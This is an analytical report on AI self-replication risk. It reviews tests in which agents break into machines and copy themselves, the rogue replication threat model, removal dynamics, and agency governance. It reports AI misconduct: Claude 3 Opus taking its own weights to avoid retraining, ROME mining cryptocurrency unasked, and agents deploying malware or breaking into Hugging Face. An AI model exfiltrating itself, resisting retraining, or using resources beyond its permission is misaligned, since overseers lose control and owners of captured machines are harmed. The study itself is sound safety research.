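The prototype also provides some of the best evidence of adaptation. Three additional machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. When the harness supplied published information about those flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure, Guan and colleagues did not rely on its logs and checked from outside whether a copy was running.

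The conditions favoured the worm, however. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none had active defences. The model kept making mistakes when it tried to install itself, so the researchers built tools for that step. With those tools, the worm successfully copied itself onto 88% of the machines it had taken over.

In the main runs, the copies did not include the model. To save hardware, the researchers let all the copies use models on a shared set of GPUs. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues describe the combined process as self-sustaining. Spreading and installing the model each worked, but no main run showed a worm relying only on models running on machines it had captured.

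### Small models on household devices

A replicator that needs data-centre GPUs has few places to go. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, asked whether small models could manage with cheap consumer electronics. They reported three main results:

- A model with 9 billion parameters, or learned numbers, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.
- A model with 26 billion parameters ran across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and could not have held it individually.
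- GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, directed a worm through a simulated network of eight Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials.

The TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second. At that speed, a 500-word answer takes about half an hour, and a job that requires 100,000 tokens of output takes three days. A model that fits on a single device would be faster but much weaker. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a model with 1 billion parameters on a household computer and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

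Small models could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that when models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Zhou and Freeman expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

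Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He noted that the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target devices required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a journalist at The Register. It also notes that Zhou and Freeman themselves call the result an upper bound on real-world success.

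Kurtzer is right that the test did not show self-replication in the strict sense. GLM-5.2 was too big for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and set up other models on them. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread. Because there was no login, the test also did not measure whether the model could break in. With only five trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to over 95%.

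The objection that the agents had instructions to spread is weaker, because the test was meant to find out whether they could. Zhou and Freeman's forecast is also narrow. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 could run on the devices it spread to, so it wouldn't need a separate server, but it would still need to get past a login.

### Whether a copy could pay its own way

A copy on a rented machine has a bill to pay. Air and colleagues put the rent for a GPU that can run the smaller Qwen models at $1–2 an hour. At $2 an hour, a copy that runs continuously needs:

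$2 × 24 hours × 30 days = $1,440 a month

Qwen3.5-122B needs two more powerful GPUs, which cost $5–8 an hour together, or $3,600–5,760 a month.

The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of whether an agent could earn such sums. It consists of real paid freelance projects, and evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

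Suppose each job pays $100 and customers pay only for acceptable work. The number of jobs a copy must attempt each month to break even is:

attempts = monthly cost ÷ (price per job × success rate)

At a success rate of 2.5%, a copy would have to attempt 576 jobs a month, or about 19 a day, to cover a monthly bill of $1,440. At 41.3%, it would need to attempt only 35 a month, slightly more than one a day. At these invented prices, covering the bill went from hopeless to easy in about a year.

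The calculation overstates the agent's chances, though, because Fable 5.2 is a closed model and a runaway copy would not have its weights. An agent could pay to use Fable 5.2 over the internet, but Anthropic could close the account. A model that fits on a $2-an-hour machine would probably succeed less often. At a 5% success rate, it would need 288 attempts a month.

The index also supplies the agent's projects, whereas a copy on its own would have to find customers, compete with other bidders, open an account in somebody's name and receive the money. *RepliBench* found models weak at passing identity checks, and a freelancer who disappoints customers more than half the time tends to lose access to the platform. The index is therefore good evidence that agents can do work people would pay for, but much weaker evidence that they could run a business. A human accomplice with a bank account could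 do most of what the agent can't, but the system would then depend on that person for support.

Agents might also make money without customers. A research team linked to Alibaba reported that its agent model ROME, while still in training, had used the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to. The team discovered this through alerts from a cloud firewall. The case does not show that the agent could have collected the money and used it to pay for another machine.

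Mining would also be a poor way to cover rent. If a GPU earned more from mining than from rental fees, its owner would have a good reason to mine with it instead. Mining makes sense mainly for someone who uses other people's computers for free, as ROME did.

A system that steals computing power has no break-even point. The worm that Guan and colleagues built ran its copies on captured machines, whose owners would have paid for the electricity. Such a system would meet the third condition without earning anything, as long as it could keep the machines or find new ones. It would have trouble persisting, because an owner who notices it can wipe the machine.

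### How to read a replication score

Headlines about these tests tend to give a single percentage. Its meaning depends on the agent's task and on what the researchers did for the agent.

| Test | Instructed to copy or spread? | Obstacles | Steps tested | What the agent copied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | None, direct access | One copy | Itself | 70% |
| Black and colleagues | Yes, task by task | Varied, mostly simple security | Singly | Depended on the task | Over 50% on 15 of 20 families, with ten tries |
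| Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | Yes | One planted flaw, no defences | Break-in and copying together, plus one chain of three | Itself | 33% |
| Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | One planted flaw, no defences | Break-in and copying together | Another company's model | 81% |
| Guan and colleagues | Yes | Planted flaws, no active defences | Chain of up to seven generations | Its harness, with the model tested separately | 62% of machines |
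| Zhou and Freeman | Yes | No login | Spread across eight devices | A different model | All eight devices in four of five trials |

All these agents had instructions to copy something, so the scores measure capability, not inclination. Evidence of capability is enough for a company worried about criminals, because the criminal will supply the instruction, but a company worried about its own agent also needs evidence about inclination.

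The evidence on whether models tend to copy themselves is mixed. In an experiment by Zhang and others, summarised by Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. In another, by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus took its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without such documents. AISI, however, saw no spontaneous attempts, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tendency therefore seems to depend on the situation. AISI's finding is reassuring about the models it tested, but less so about agents that run for days and meet situations that testers didn't anticipate.

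Missing defences usually make a score too high, but testers' choices can also make it too low. Palisade did not tune its harness or train any model for the task, but a determined attacker might do both. Guan and colleagues found that the harness matters a great deal when they added tools for installing copies. A low score with a simple harness is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot replicate.

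Scores for single steps and for whole chains measure different things. A model that succeeds at each of five steps 80% of the time completes the whole chain only about 33% of the time, but raising its success rate to 95% per step would raise its completion rate to 77%. Opus 4.6 showed how quickly such a rise can happen, since Opus 4 could already do the first step and lacked only the later ones.

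### Whether newer tests have settled the doubts

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic sceptical assessment. It reviews 19 studies of eight properties that might let an AI system escape human control. Three of its authors rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered all of it, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they found had conflicting results.

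The review appeared in October 2026 but covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Claude Opus 4, which succeeded in 6% of Palisade's runs, dates from that period. The later tests have made the rating out of date on whether a model can make a working copy of itself and whether that copy can make another. Qwen3.6-27B did both with its own weights, from a single instruction.

In their review, Uuk and colleagues rated no study highly on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. The tests of 2026 share this weakness, because all of them removed defences, provided the targets or both. Zhou and Freeman themselves write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

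| Condition | Best evidence so far | What remains untested or unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Making a working copy | Qwen3.6-27B, 33% of runs on an easy target | Ordinary defences, finding a target |
| The copy doing the same | One chain across four machines, and up to seven generations of a worm | The same with active defences |
| Obtaining computing power and money | Captured machines in a laboratory, and 41.3% on paid projects | Identity checks, customers, collecting payment |
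| Persisting | Seven days in a network that nobody defended | Months, with people trying to remove it |
| Adapting | Attacks on newly published flaws, and notes to later copies | Closed accounts, lost machines, defenders who also adapt |

Uuk and colleagues suspect that evidence about the most dangerous abilities will never be fully realistic, because no responsible researcher would release a replicator on the internet to see how far it got. Testers could still make their tests much more realistic. None of the end-to-end tests described here, for example, required a copy to pay for anything. Testers could run a system for several months in a sealed network with ordinary defences, give it a simulated economy with identity checks and a monthly bill, and have a team try to remove it.

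## Judging whether self-replicating systems could be stopped

Ordinary oversight depends on an operator, a person or company that can withdraw an agent's access, money or power. Approvals work because the agent has to wait for them, and monitors work because the operator controls the machines that keep the logs. A self-sustaining population of copies would have no operator and would run on machines whose owners mostly did not know it was there.

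*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a population of self-replicating agents that outlives its original task and keeps running without anybody's authorisation. Once it has spread across several organisations, none of them can shut all of it down. Air and colleagues likewise write that there would be "no single off switch". The company that deployed the first agent can do most of its work before the agents spread, by capping the number of copies and their total spending. After that, security staff, internet providers and device owners have to find the copies one machine at a time. Overseers would be trying to remove copies faster than new ones appear, rather than trying to catch harmful actions.

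### Copying against removal

The basic model has two rates. If N is the number of copies, r the rate at which each copy makes new ones and m the rate at which people remove them, then:

change in N per day = (r − m) × N

The population grows exponentially if r is larger than m and shrinks if r is smaller. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double within days. If it doubles every five days, 100 copies become about 115 after one day, and defenders have to remove 15 of the 115, or 13%, every day to keep the population at 100.

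We can also express removal as a half-life, the time defenders take to remove half of the copies that exist today. Growth stops when the half-life equals the doubling time. Otherwise:

1 ÷ actual doubling time = 1 ÷ doubling time without removals − 1 ÷ half-life

Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If companies removed each copy as soon as they detected it, the copies would have a half-life of about 10 days, and a population that would otherwise double every five days would double every 10 days.

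| Doubling time without removals | Removals needed to stop growth | Half-life of 10 days | Half-life of 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% an hour | Doubles every hour | Doubles every hour |
| 1 day | 50% a day | Doubles every 1.1 days | Doubles every 1.5 days |
| 5 days | 13% a day | Doubles every 10 days | Halves every 7.5 days |
| 20 days | 3.4% a day | Halves every 20 days | Halves every 3.5 days |

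The first row has some basis in evidence, since each copy in the Palisade tests took 30 to 60 minutes. That figure excludes the search for a suitable machine, which outside a laboratory would probably take far longer than copying the files.

A partial clean-up reduces the population only temporarily. If defenders remove 99% of 10,000 copies and then relax, the remaining 100 grow back to 10,000 in 33 days. Removing copies early is much more effective, because a small population can die out by chance. If copies multiply at twice the rate at which people remove them, a population that starts with one copy has an even chance of dying out, while one that starts with ten has about one chance in a thousand.

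Real rates would change over time. Copying would slow as vulnerable machines ran out. Removal might speed up once the news broke, then slow again when mostly well-hidden copies were left.

### The rogue replication threat model

In November 2024 METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which, as Air and colleagues summarise it, treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Nothing in that definition requires superhuman intelligence or hostile goals. For such agents to do serious harm, five things would have to happen:

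1. An agent runs where its developer cannot reach it, because somebody released or stole the model's weights or because the agent took them.
2. It obtains computing power, by renting machines or capturing them.
3. The copies make further copies faster than people remove them.
4. The population survives a deliberate campaign to shut it down.
5. The copies use their position to do something damaging.

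In 2025 there was less evidence that models could complete the steps after the second. In the AI Security Institute's tests, models could rent machines but struggled to keep copies running on them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR's estimate that autonomous replication would require a time horizon of weeks, far longer than GPT-5's.

That gap has narrowed considerably. If horizons keep doubling at the rate METR reported, the best models will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in under six months. The 2026 laboratory tests also suggest that models can copy themselves with horizons much shorter than weeks, at least on easy targets. The weeks-long threshold now looks more relevant to the fourth step, which nobody has tested.

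Arguments about that step largely concern computing power. Cloud companies own many of the chips that suit large models. They can check their customers and close accounts, and would presumably become stricter about both after a first serious incident. Rented computing power would then get harder to obtain just as the population needed more of it.

The counterargument is that the population could split into hundreds of separate cells, each with its own accounts and way of hiding, so that finding one would not expose the rest. Hacker networks and insurgent groups have survived long campaigns this way. But the cells would need to differ from one another, which is difficult for copies of one model, and a detection method that worked on one cell might well work on fifty. Agents of roughly human ability could plausibly be hard to eliminate completely, but this is a much weaker claim than saying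 their numbers would grow without limit.

### A threshold in the number of agents

In the basic model, whether a population grows does not depend on its size. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) drops that assumption by letting agents help each other break into new machines. The idea comes from ecology. In 1932 Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone, and ecologists now know of species that die out below a certain number and grow above it.

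Crawley and Tanaka count an AI system as a member of the population only if it can help to add more members, so a copied file that nobody runs does not count. All N agents work together on one attempt at a time to gain computing power, and the attempt succeeds with probability p(N). If it does, the population gains κ new agents for each existing one. Meanwhile, a fraction μ of the agents is lost during each attempt. The expected growth per agent is:

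κ × p(N) − μ

The population therefore grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ. If the agents worked separately, their chance of success would not depend on N, and neither would the direction of growth. With teamwork, Crawley and Tanaka assume that a larger group fails less often:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate in a test with N₀ agents, and β measures how much extra agents help. In their illustration, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to grow, and β is 0.035, so doubling the number of agents makes failure only 2.4% less likely. The success rate reaches 20% at about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population decline and might call the model safe, even though a population of 500 copies would grow.

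The threshold is extremely sensitive to the inputs. It would rise from 463 to about 21,000 if defenders raised the loss rate by half, and fall to about 82 if they let the loss rate drop by a quarter. A modest improvement in removal could therefore make a large difference, but this sensitivity also makes any particular number unreliable as a safe limit.

A threshold would also help defenders because a clean-up would not have to remove every copy. In the basic model, 100 survivors of a clean-up grow back. If the threshold is 463, they are too few to sustain themselves and die out.

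Several of the assumptions favour growth. One successful attempt has to open the way for every agent at once, as a shared password might. Computing power never runs out, and a population of 10,000 is no more likely to attract attention per agent than a population of ten. Crawley and Tanaka say that both the gains and the losses could vary with population size in a fuller model. They also try other assumptions about teamwork:

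| How the useful work changes as agents join | When the population grows |
|---|---|
| In proportion to their number | Above about 463 agents |
| Less than in proportion | Above about 1,714 |
| Levels off, for example because one coordinator has to read everything | Above about 550, or never if β is below about 0.026 |
| Falls once the group gets too crowded | Only between about 761 and 2,610 |

There is very little data to choose between them. OpenAI has published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Fitting the formula to these results gives values of β from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other inputs unchanged, the threshold then ranges from about 1,800 agents down to about 90. Each fit uses only three data points, and the test did not involve adding agents to a population.

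Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy model and do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold. Their practical point is sound even without exact numbers. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published multi-agent results on cybersecurity cover at most 16 agents. The Hugging Face break-in involved far more than 16, though OpenAI could still switch them off.

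### What would make removal hard

The strongest reason for concern is that nobody can recall open weights. Nolan contrasts small downloadable models with the largest commercial ones, some of which may have more than 5 trillion parameters. The largest models have to run in data centres, where the developer can monitor them and shut them down. A company that hosts downloads could delete a dangerous model from its site, and this would have some effect, since a few of the agents in the Palisade tests downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them across. But other people would still have the file, and it would still be on every machine running a copy.

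WannaCry, an ordinary worm that spread in 2017, had two weaknesses that an agent planning its own attacks may lack. It relied on a particular flaw in Windows, so updated computers were immune, and a researcher stopped most of the spread by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran. An agent can also cope with devices that its maker never considered. Patching still slows copying by reducing the number of easy targets, but it does not remove existing copies.

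Even ordinary worms can last for years. Conficker appeared in 2008, after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used, and still infected millions of computers. It persisted because many owners never updated or cleaned their machines. Household gadgets are worse, because many get no updates at all and nobody is responsible for watching them. The 10-day detection figure comes from companies, so it is probably much too low for a television box.

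### What would make removal easier

The same gadgets run language models very poorly. At the speed Zhou and Freeman measured on their television boxes, a thousand captured boxes would together produce about 26 tokens per second, or perhaps 20 words. That is very little reasoning for an entire population, and each copy would have to use some of its share to keep itself running.

A system that copies itself onto better hardware is more likely to be noticed. Experts interviewed by Live Science expect that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would generate a lot of suspicious traffic. At 100 megabits per second, the 119 gigabytes of the larger Qwen model would take over two and a half hours to transfer. Running the model then occupies an expensive chip, which the owner is likely to want to reclaim.

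Air and colleagues agree that such activity is detectable in principle, but they found no fixed pattern to look for, because their agents moved the files in several ways and set up each copy differently. An ordinary office would probably notice the large transfers and heavy chip use. Both are normal at companies that work with AI, which are the most likely to own suitable machines, so a busy AI laboratory might not notice a copy.

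Replicating agents would also have to compete with criminals, who already fight over poorly protected machines and often remove other intruders' software once they get in. An agent may find that someone else already controls an easy target, or that the owner secured it after an earlier break-in.

Import AI (2026) suggests that people may need to release defensive AI agents onto the internet to counter hostile ones. These agents could raise the removal rate considerably if they worked within networks whose owners had invited them. Sending them into strangers' machines would be riskier, because it would give another population of agents broad access with little supervision. David Lie of the University of Toronto, quoted in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, calls the 2026 worm prototype a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures quickly.

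For now, the reasons to doubt explosive growth seem stronger than the reasons for concern. Small models are too slow and error-prone, and too few machines can run large ones. But both obstacles come from limits in hardware and efficiency, and both are shrinking. The reasons for concern are more lasting, because no foreseeable development will make it possible to recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

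### Many weak copies or a few capable ones

Stopping a system's growth prevents only the harms that require many copies, such as flooding websites with traffic, running frauds against millions of people and wearing out security teams. Crawley and Tanaka report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of another such harm, in which a swarm of agents takes over internet infrastructure through persistent networks of captured machines.

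Other harms need only a few copies. One capable agent could steal a dangerous file, extort a hospital or slip malicious code into a software package that thousands of companies install. Twenty copies that never multiplied could do this while the growth model showed a population under control. They might also be harder to detect than a spreading population, because there are fewer of them and they make no suspicious transfers to new machines.

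Hardware limits make it difficult for a self-replicating system to be both widespread and highly capable. The models that could spread to millions of devices are the weakest, and the most capable ones need machines that are scarce and closely watched. Defenders should therefore measure success against many weak copies by the removal rate, and against a few capable ones by whether critical systems can resist a skilled intruder and recover from offline backups. This trade-off will offer less protection if models keep getting smaller without getting weaker.

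### Whether a person or the system starts it

Air and colleagues expect that criminals and government-aligned groups would be interested in releasing a replicator on purpose. They might want to gather intelligence, evade sanctions or keep their access to a network after its owner has tried to remove them. Such groups can use an open-weight model and remove its refusal training, so the original developer's safety training offers little protection. Patching, monitoring and law enforcement offer more, though arresting the person who released the replicator would not stop the copies.

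If a system starts replicating without being told to, the first obstacle is getting a copy of its own weights. A developer can keep the weights on guarded servers, limit what leaves those servers and cap how many agents may run. But an agent that cannot copy its own weights could install someone else's model, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when told to, and pass its instructions on to that model.

There is still little evidence that AI systems would start replicating on their own. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes the closest recent case. Anthropic told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, and the agents deployed self-replicating malware against each other. This is worrying, but the agents spread the malware to win a dispute over their task, not to multiply or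 to keep running after the task ended.

A developer whose system has escaped also knows things the victims of a criminal's replicator would not, such as which model is spreading and how it tends to behave. Sharing this information quickly could help more than any later clean-up. At a doubling time of five days, a week's delay leaves defenders with 2.6 times as many copies to find. At that rate, a single copy would become about 4,000 in the two months Anthropic took to discover the false police tip, if nobody removed any.

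## Deciding how much agency to allow and when to reassess

The most useful decisions come before an agent runs, when someone chooses its tools, accounts and freedoms. Refusing an agent an account takes a minute, but removing self-replicating copies of it from other people's machines would be slow and might never fully succeed.

### Weighing benefit against the harm that gets through

The basic rule is to stop adding permission when the next addition would cost more than it brings in. The cost includes the harm that oversight fails to catch and the price of the oversight itself:

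extra benefit > extra harm that gets through + extra cost of oversight

Oversight can take a lot of resources. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

The table applies the rule to the research group's choice between C, which asks before it spends money, and D, which runs continuously on its own budget. The benefits and oversight costs are invented, and the harm figures for the first three rows come from the earlier estimate. In the last row, D can read outside sources but cannot change them, and a person makes its purchases and sends its emails once a week.

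| Configuration | Benefit per week | Harm that gets through | Cost of oversight | Net | Net if harm is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | $1,000 | $16 | $100 | $884 | $740 |
| D as first planned | $3,000 | $6,720 | $100 | −$3,820 | −$64,300 |
| D with a spending cap | $3,000 | $672 | $200 | $2,128 | −$3,920 |
| D with read-only access | $2,500 | $67 | $300 | $2,133 | $1,530 |

The rule excludes D as first planned. The two restricted versions of D are almost equal and both beat C, but the group shouldn't trust its figures enough to treat the two versions as interchangeable. The chance of a harmful action differed by a factor of about 5,000 between two sets of tests in 2026. Read-only access is the better choice because it depends less on the estimate being right. If the harm is ten times higher than estimated, the capped version loses money and the read-only version still does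 well.

An average is also a poor guide to losses that would end the project, such as D's $5 million error, which has about a 7% chance of happening each year. If D brought in $10,000 a week, it would still meet the rule. The group needs a separate rule against granting any permission that could cause a loss the group cannot survive, unless something other than the agent's own judgement prevents that loss.

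The rule also goes wrong when the person applying it counts only their own losses. Suppose outsiders bear 90% of the harm D does, for example because it leaks their data. D as first planned would then net the group $2,228 a week, far more than C, while everyone together would still be $3,820 worse off. Zheng and colleagues tell companies not to give an agent more autonomy than they are prepared to be accountable for. That is good advice, but a company that can avoid paying for the damage has little reason to take it, which is the main argument for laws and insurance.

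### Raising permission one step at a time

The most cautious way to apply the rule is to start the system at a permission level well below what it could handle and raise that level as evidence comes in. Zheng and colleagues favour small steps that the company can reverse, and expect most real applications to stay within the lowest three of their five permission levels.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* describes several ways to set the steps. A checkpoint is a pause at a fixed point in the work, regardless of the agent's confidence in its output. An escalation is a pause that the agent starts when its confidence is low or the inputs contradict each other. Escalation requires less attention, but it cannot catch an error the agent does not detect. D had high confidence that the $4,000 dataset cost $40, so it would have had no reason to escalate. A checkpoint before every payment would have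 caught the mistake if somebody had read the amount.

People who want to extend agency faster can argue that an agent that has worked for months without trouble has earned some trust, and that restricting it tightly wastes money. How much trust it has earned depends on how rare the feared event is. After n actions with no harmful one, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Showing that C's rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean actions, or about seven and a half weeks at C's pace. Showing that D makes a $5 million error less than once in 100 million actions would take 300 million clean actions, or about 34 years at D's pace.

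A track record is therefore good evidence about common, moderate harms but nearly worthless for rare disasters. It is also reliable only if somebody would have noticed each harmful action, and if the model and its working conditions stay the same. Neither is likely to hold for even one year, let alone 34. Permissions that could lead to a disaster need a different justification, such as a limit that would hold even if the agent behaved badly.

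### Dials and ceilings on agency itself

Restricting tools leaves the model's tendencies unchanged. Boddy and Joseph propose also changing these tendencies with agency sliders for rigidity, independence and persistence. Each slider would have a target between −1 and 1. While the model ran, a probe would measure the current level from its internal activity, and a controller would adjust that activity until the measurement matched the target.

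The best argument for controlling agency through a system's internal state is that an agent can mislead anyone who monitors its outputs, but would find it harder to disguise its internal state. Adjusting agency by degrees also allows finer control than switching it on or off. If this worked, regulators could require tests at standard agency levels, set lower limits for sensitive industries, and impose a maximum on all systems, much as they limit emissions. Insurers could push developers towards lower agency by charging more for high-agency systems, as car insurers helped push manufacturers towards airbags. A premium that reflected D's expected harm would make the research group pay for damage whose cost now falls on others.

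Boddy and Joseph say that their untested approach needs validation across different agents and fields. A slider might change the measured level of agency but not the agent's behaviour, or it might make the agent worse at its job. The right settings are also uncertain. They suggest high persistence for an agent running critical infrastructure, for reliability, yet persistence was the dimension that mattered most when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A power-grid agent that keeps trying to complete an impossible task could be more dangerous than one that stops and calls an engineer.

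A ceiling on agency would be hard to enforce on open-weight models, because anyone who runs the model can remove the controller. It could still apply to commercial services, which run the most capable models. For now, regulators can limit tools, spending and running time, which they already know how to measure.

### Ruling out full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face took a firmer position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They define a fully autonomous system as one that can write and run its own code beyond any limits set in advance. They argue that risks to people grow as people hand over control, and that systems which keep some human control offer a better balance of risk and benefit. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People checked other warning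 systems and found no attack. A fully automatic system might have responded before anyone could check.

The argument is strongest where a single mistake can't be undone and a human check takes little effort compared with what is at stake. It is weaker as a general law. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* cites the argument with approval, but its example of a system that scans legislation around the clock suggests that more autonomy adds little risk when a system can only read its outside sources. Mitchell and her colleagues could accept this, since a read-only monitor has limits and so is not fully autonomous in their sense. D as first planned is closer to the systems they argue against, because it can start copies of itself and write code to reach new services.

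A company might reply that if it holds back, a less careful competitor will build the same thing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a version of this argument about AI development in general, saying that if only careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections will determine the pace of development. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. But it promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained.

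The competitor argument has some force for a leading laboratory, but hardly any for an ordinary deployer. If the research group declines to run D, no rival gains the power to endanger the world. Where the argument applies, it supports a rule that binds every developer.

### Systems that predict but do not act

The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues suggested in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the most capable AI should have no agency. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it to please or imitate people. One part, a model, would generate theories to account for the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their own uncertainty so that the system would not sound sure when several theories fit the data.

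Such a system could help with research and also act as a guard. Before D sent an email, the guard would estimate the probability that sending it would cause harm, and block it if that probability was too high. Ordinary AI monitors already do something similar, but they may share blind spots with the agents they watch. Bengio and colleagues hope that a system trained only to predict would have no goal of its own that could bias its answers.

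In June 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue the idea, with roughly $30 million from donors. That is enough for serious research but far less than leading companies spend on agents. The 2025 paper is a research plan. The guard depends mainly on the assumption that a very capable predictor would stay free of goals, which still needs testing at scale. Boddy and Joseph see their sliders as a compromise that would keep some of the benefits of limited agents.

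A predictor can also easily become part of an agent. Someone can ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, take that action, report the result and ask again. A few lines of code can automate this.

The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would keep doing exactly that. He was responding to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, to build AI as a tool like Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driving to the user. Branwen's argument has two parts:

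1. Agents are worth more money. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, so a competitor who removes the person gets the work done faster and more cheaply.
2. Agents can become more intelligent. A system that chooses which data to examine, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem can learn and reason better than one that only processes what people give it.

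Events have largely supported Branwen. Announcing the latest rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled that language models were "essentially chat interfaces" in September 2023. Two and a half years later, they could browse the web, run code and take long series of actions on their own. The second part of his argument also fits the history, because coding agents find and fix their mistakes by feeding their results back into the model.

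But the argument shows only that there is pressure towards agents, and that pressure depends on who pays when things go wrong. ExxonMobil keeps the system that advises on oil wells as a tool because the company would bear the cost of a wrong choice. The first part of Branwen's argument assumes that removing the person saves more than it costs. In the table above, it saves the group $2,000 a week but adds more than $6,700 in harm. If people paid for the harm their agents do, there would be fewer agents like D, though probably still a great many like C.

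### What the law requires

No major law sets a maximum level of agency. The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating agency and oversight together. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risks, the level of autonomy and the setting. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it with a button or similar control. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

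These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, a company can use Article 14 as a design guide but does not have to follow it.

The Act assigns risk mainly by use, such as hiring, credit or policing, so a literature-review agent would probably not count as high-risk, however much money it could spend. Osmond and Jego also object that the Act relies on a system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, although nobody can foresee the individual steps an agent will take. They add that the Act's split between the provider who develops a system and the deployer who uses it breaks down when a deployer puts somebody else's open-weight model in a loop and connects it to a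 live database. The Act partly addresses this, because a company that turns a system to a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. That rule doesn't cover agents that are dangerous because of their access rather than their official purpose.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, addresses agents directly but is voluntary. It recommends that organisations assess and limit risks before deployment, partly by restricting the tools and data an agent can use. It also recommends that they decide which steps, such as irreversible ones, need human approval. The framework covers technical controls and what users need to know to use agents responsibly. This is close to the approach the table supports, and a company could adopt it without waiting for a law.

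Political leaders went further in late 2026, at least in words. UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on November 30 for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). China's account of that month's talks between Presidents Trump and Xi used similar language. Neither statement specifies what control means in practice. D would count as controlled on a loose reading, because the group can switch it off, but not on a strict one, because nobody approves its actions.

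### Why self-replication stopped being a threshold

Leading AI companies also set thresholds for themselves, promising stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. OpenAI and Anthropic both used to include self-replication among these abilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) splits what the company previously called model autonomy into several categories. Self-improvement remained a tracked category, for which OpenAI tests every covered model and prepares safeguards. Autonomous replication and adaptation became a research category because the threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature". According to Fortune (2025), several commentators welcomed the new version's greater emphasis on autonomous replication. Air and colleagues point out that the risk of replication no longer blocks a release. Both are right, since the framework lists the risk separately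 but the only response it provides is to make it a tracked category.

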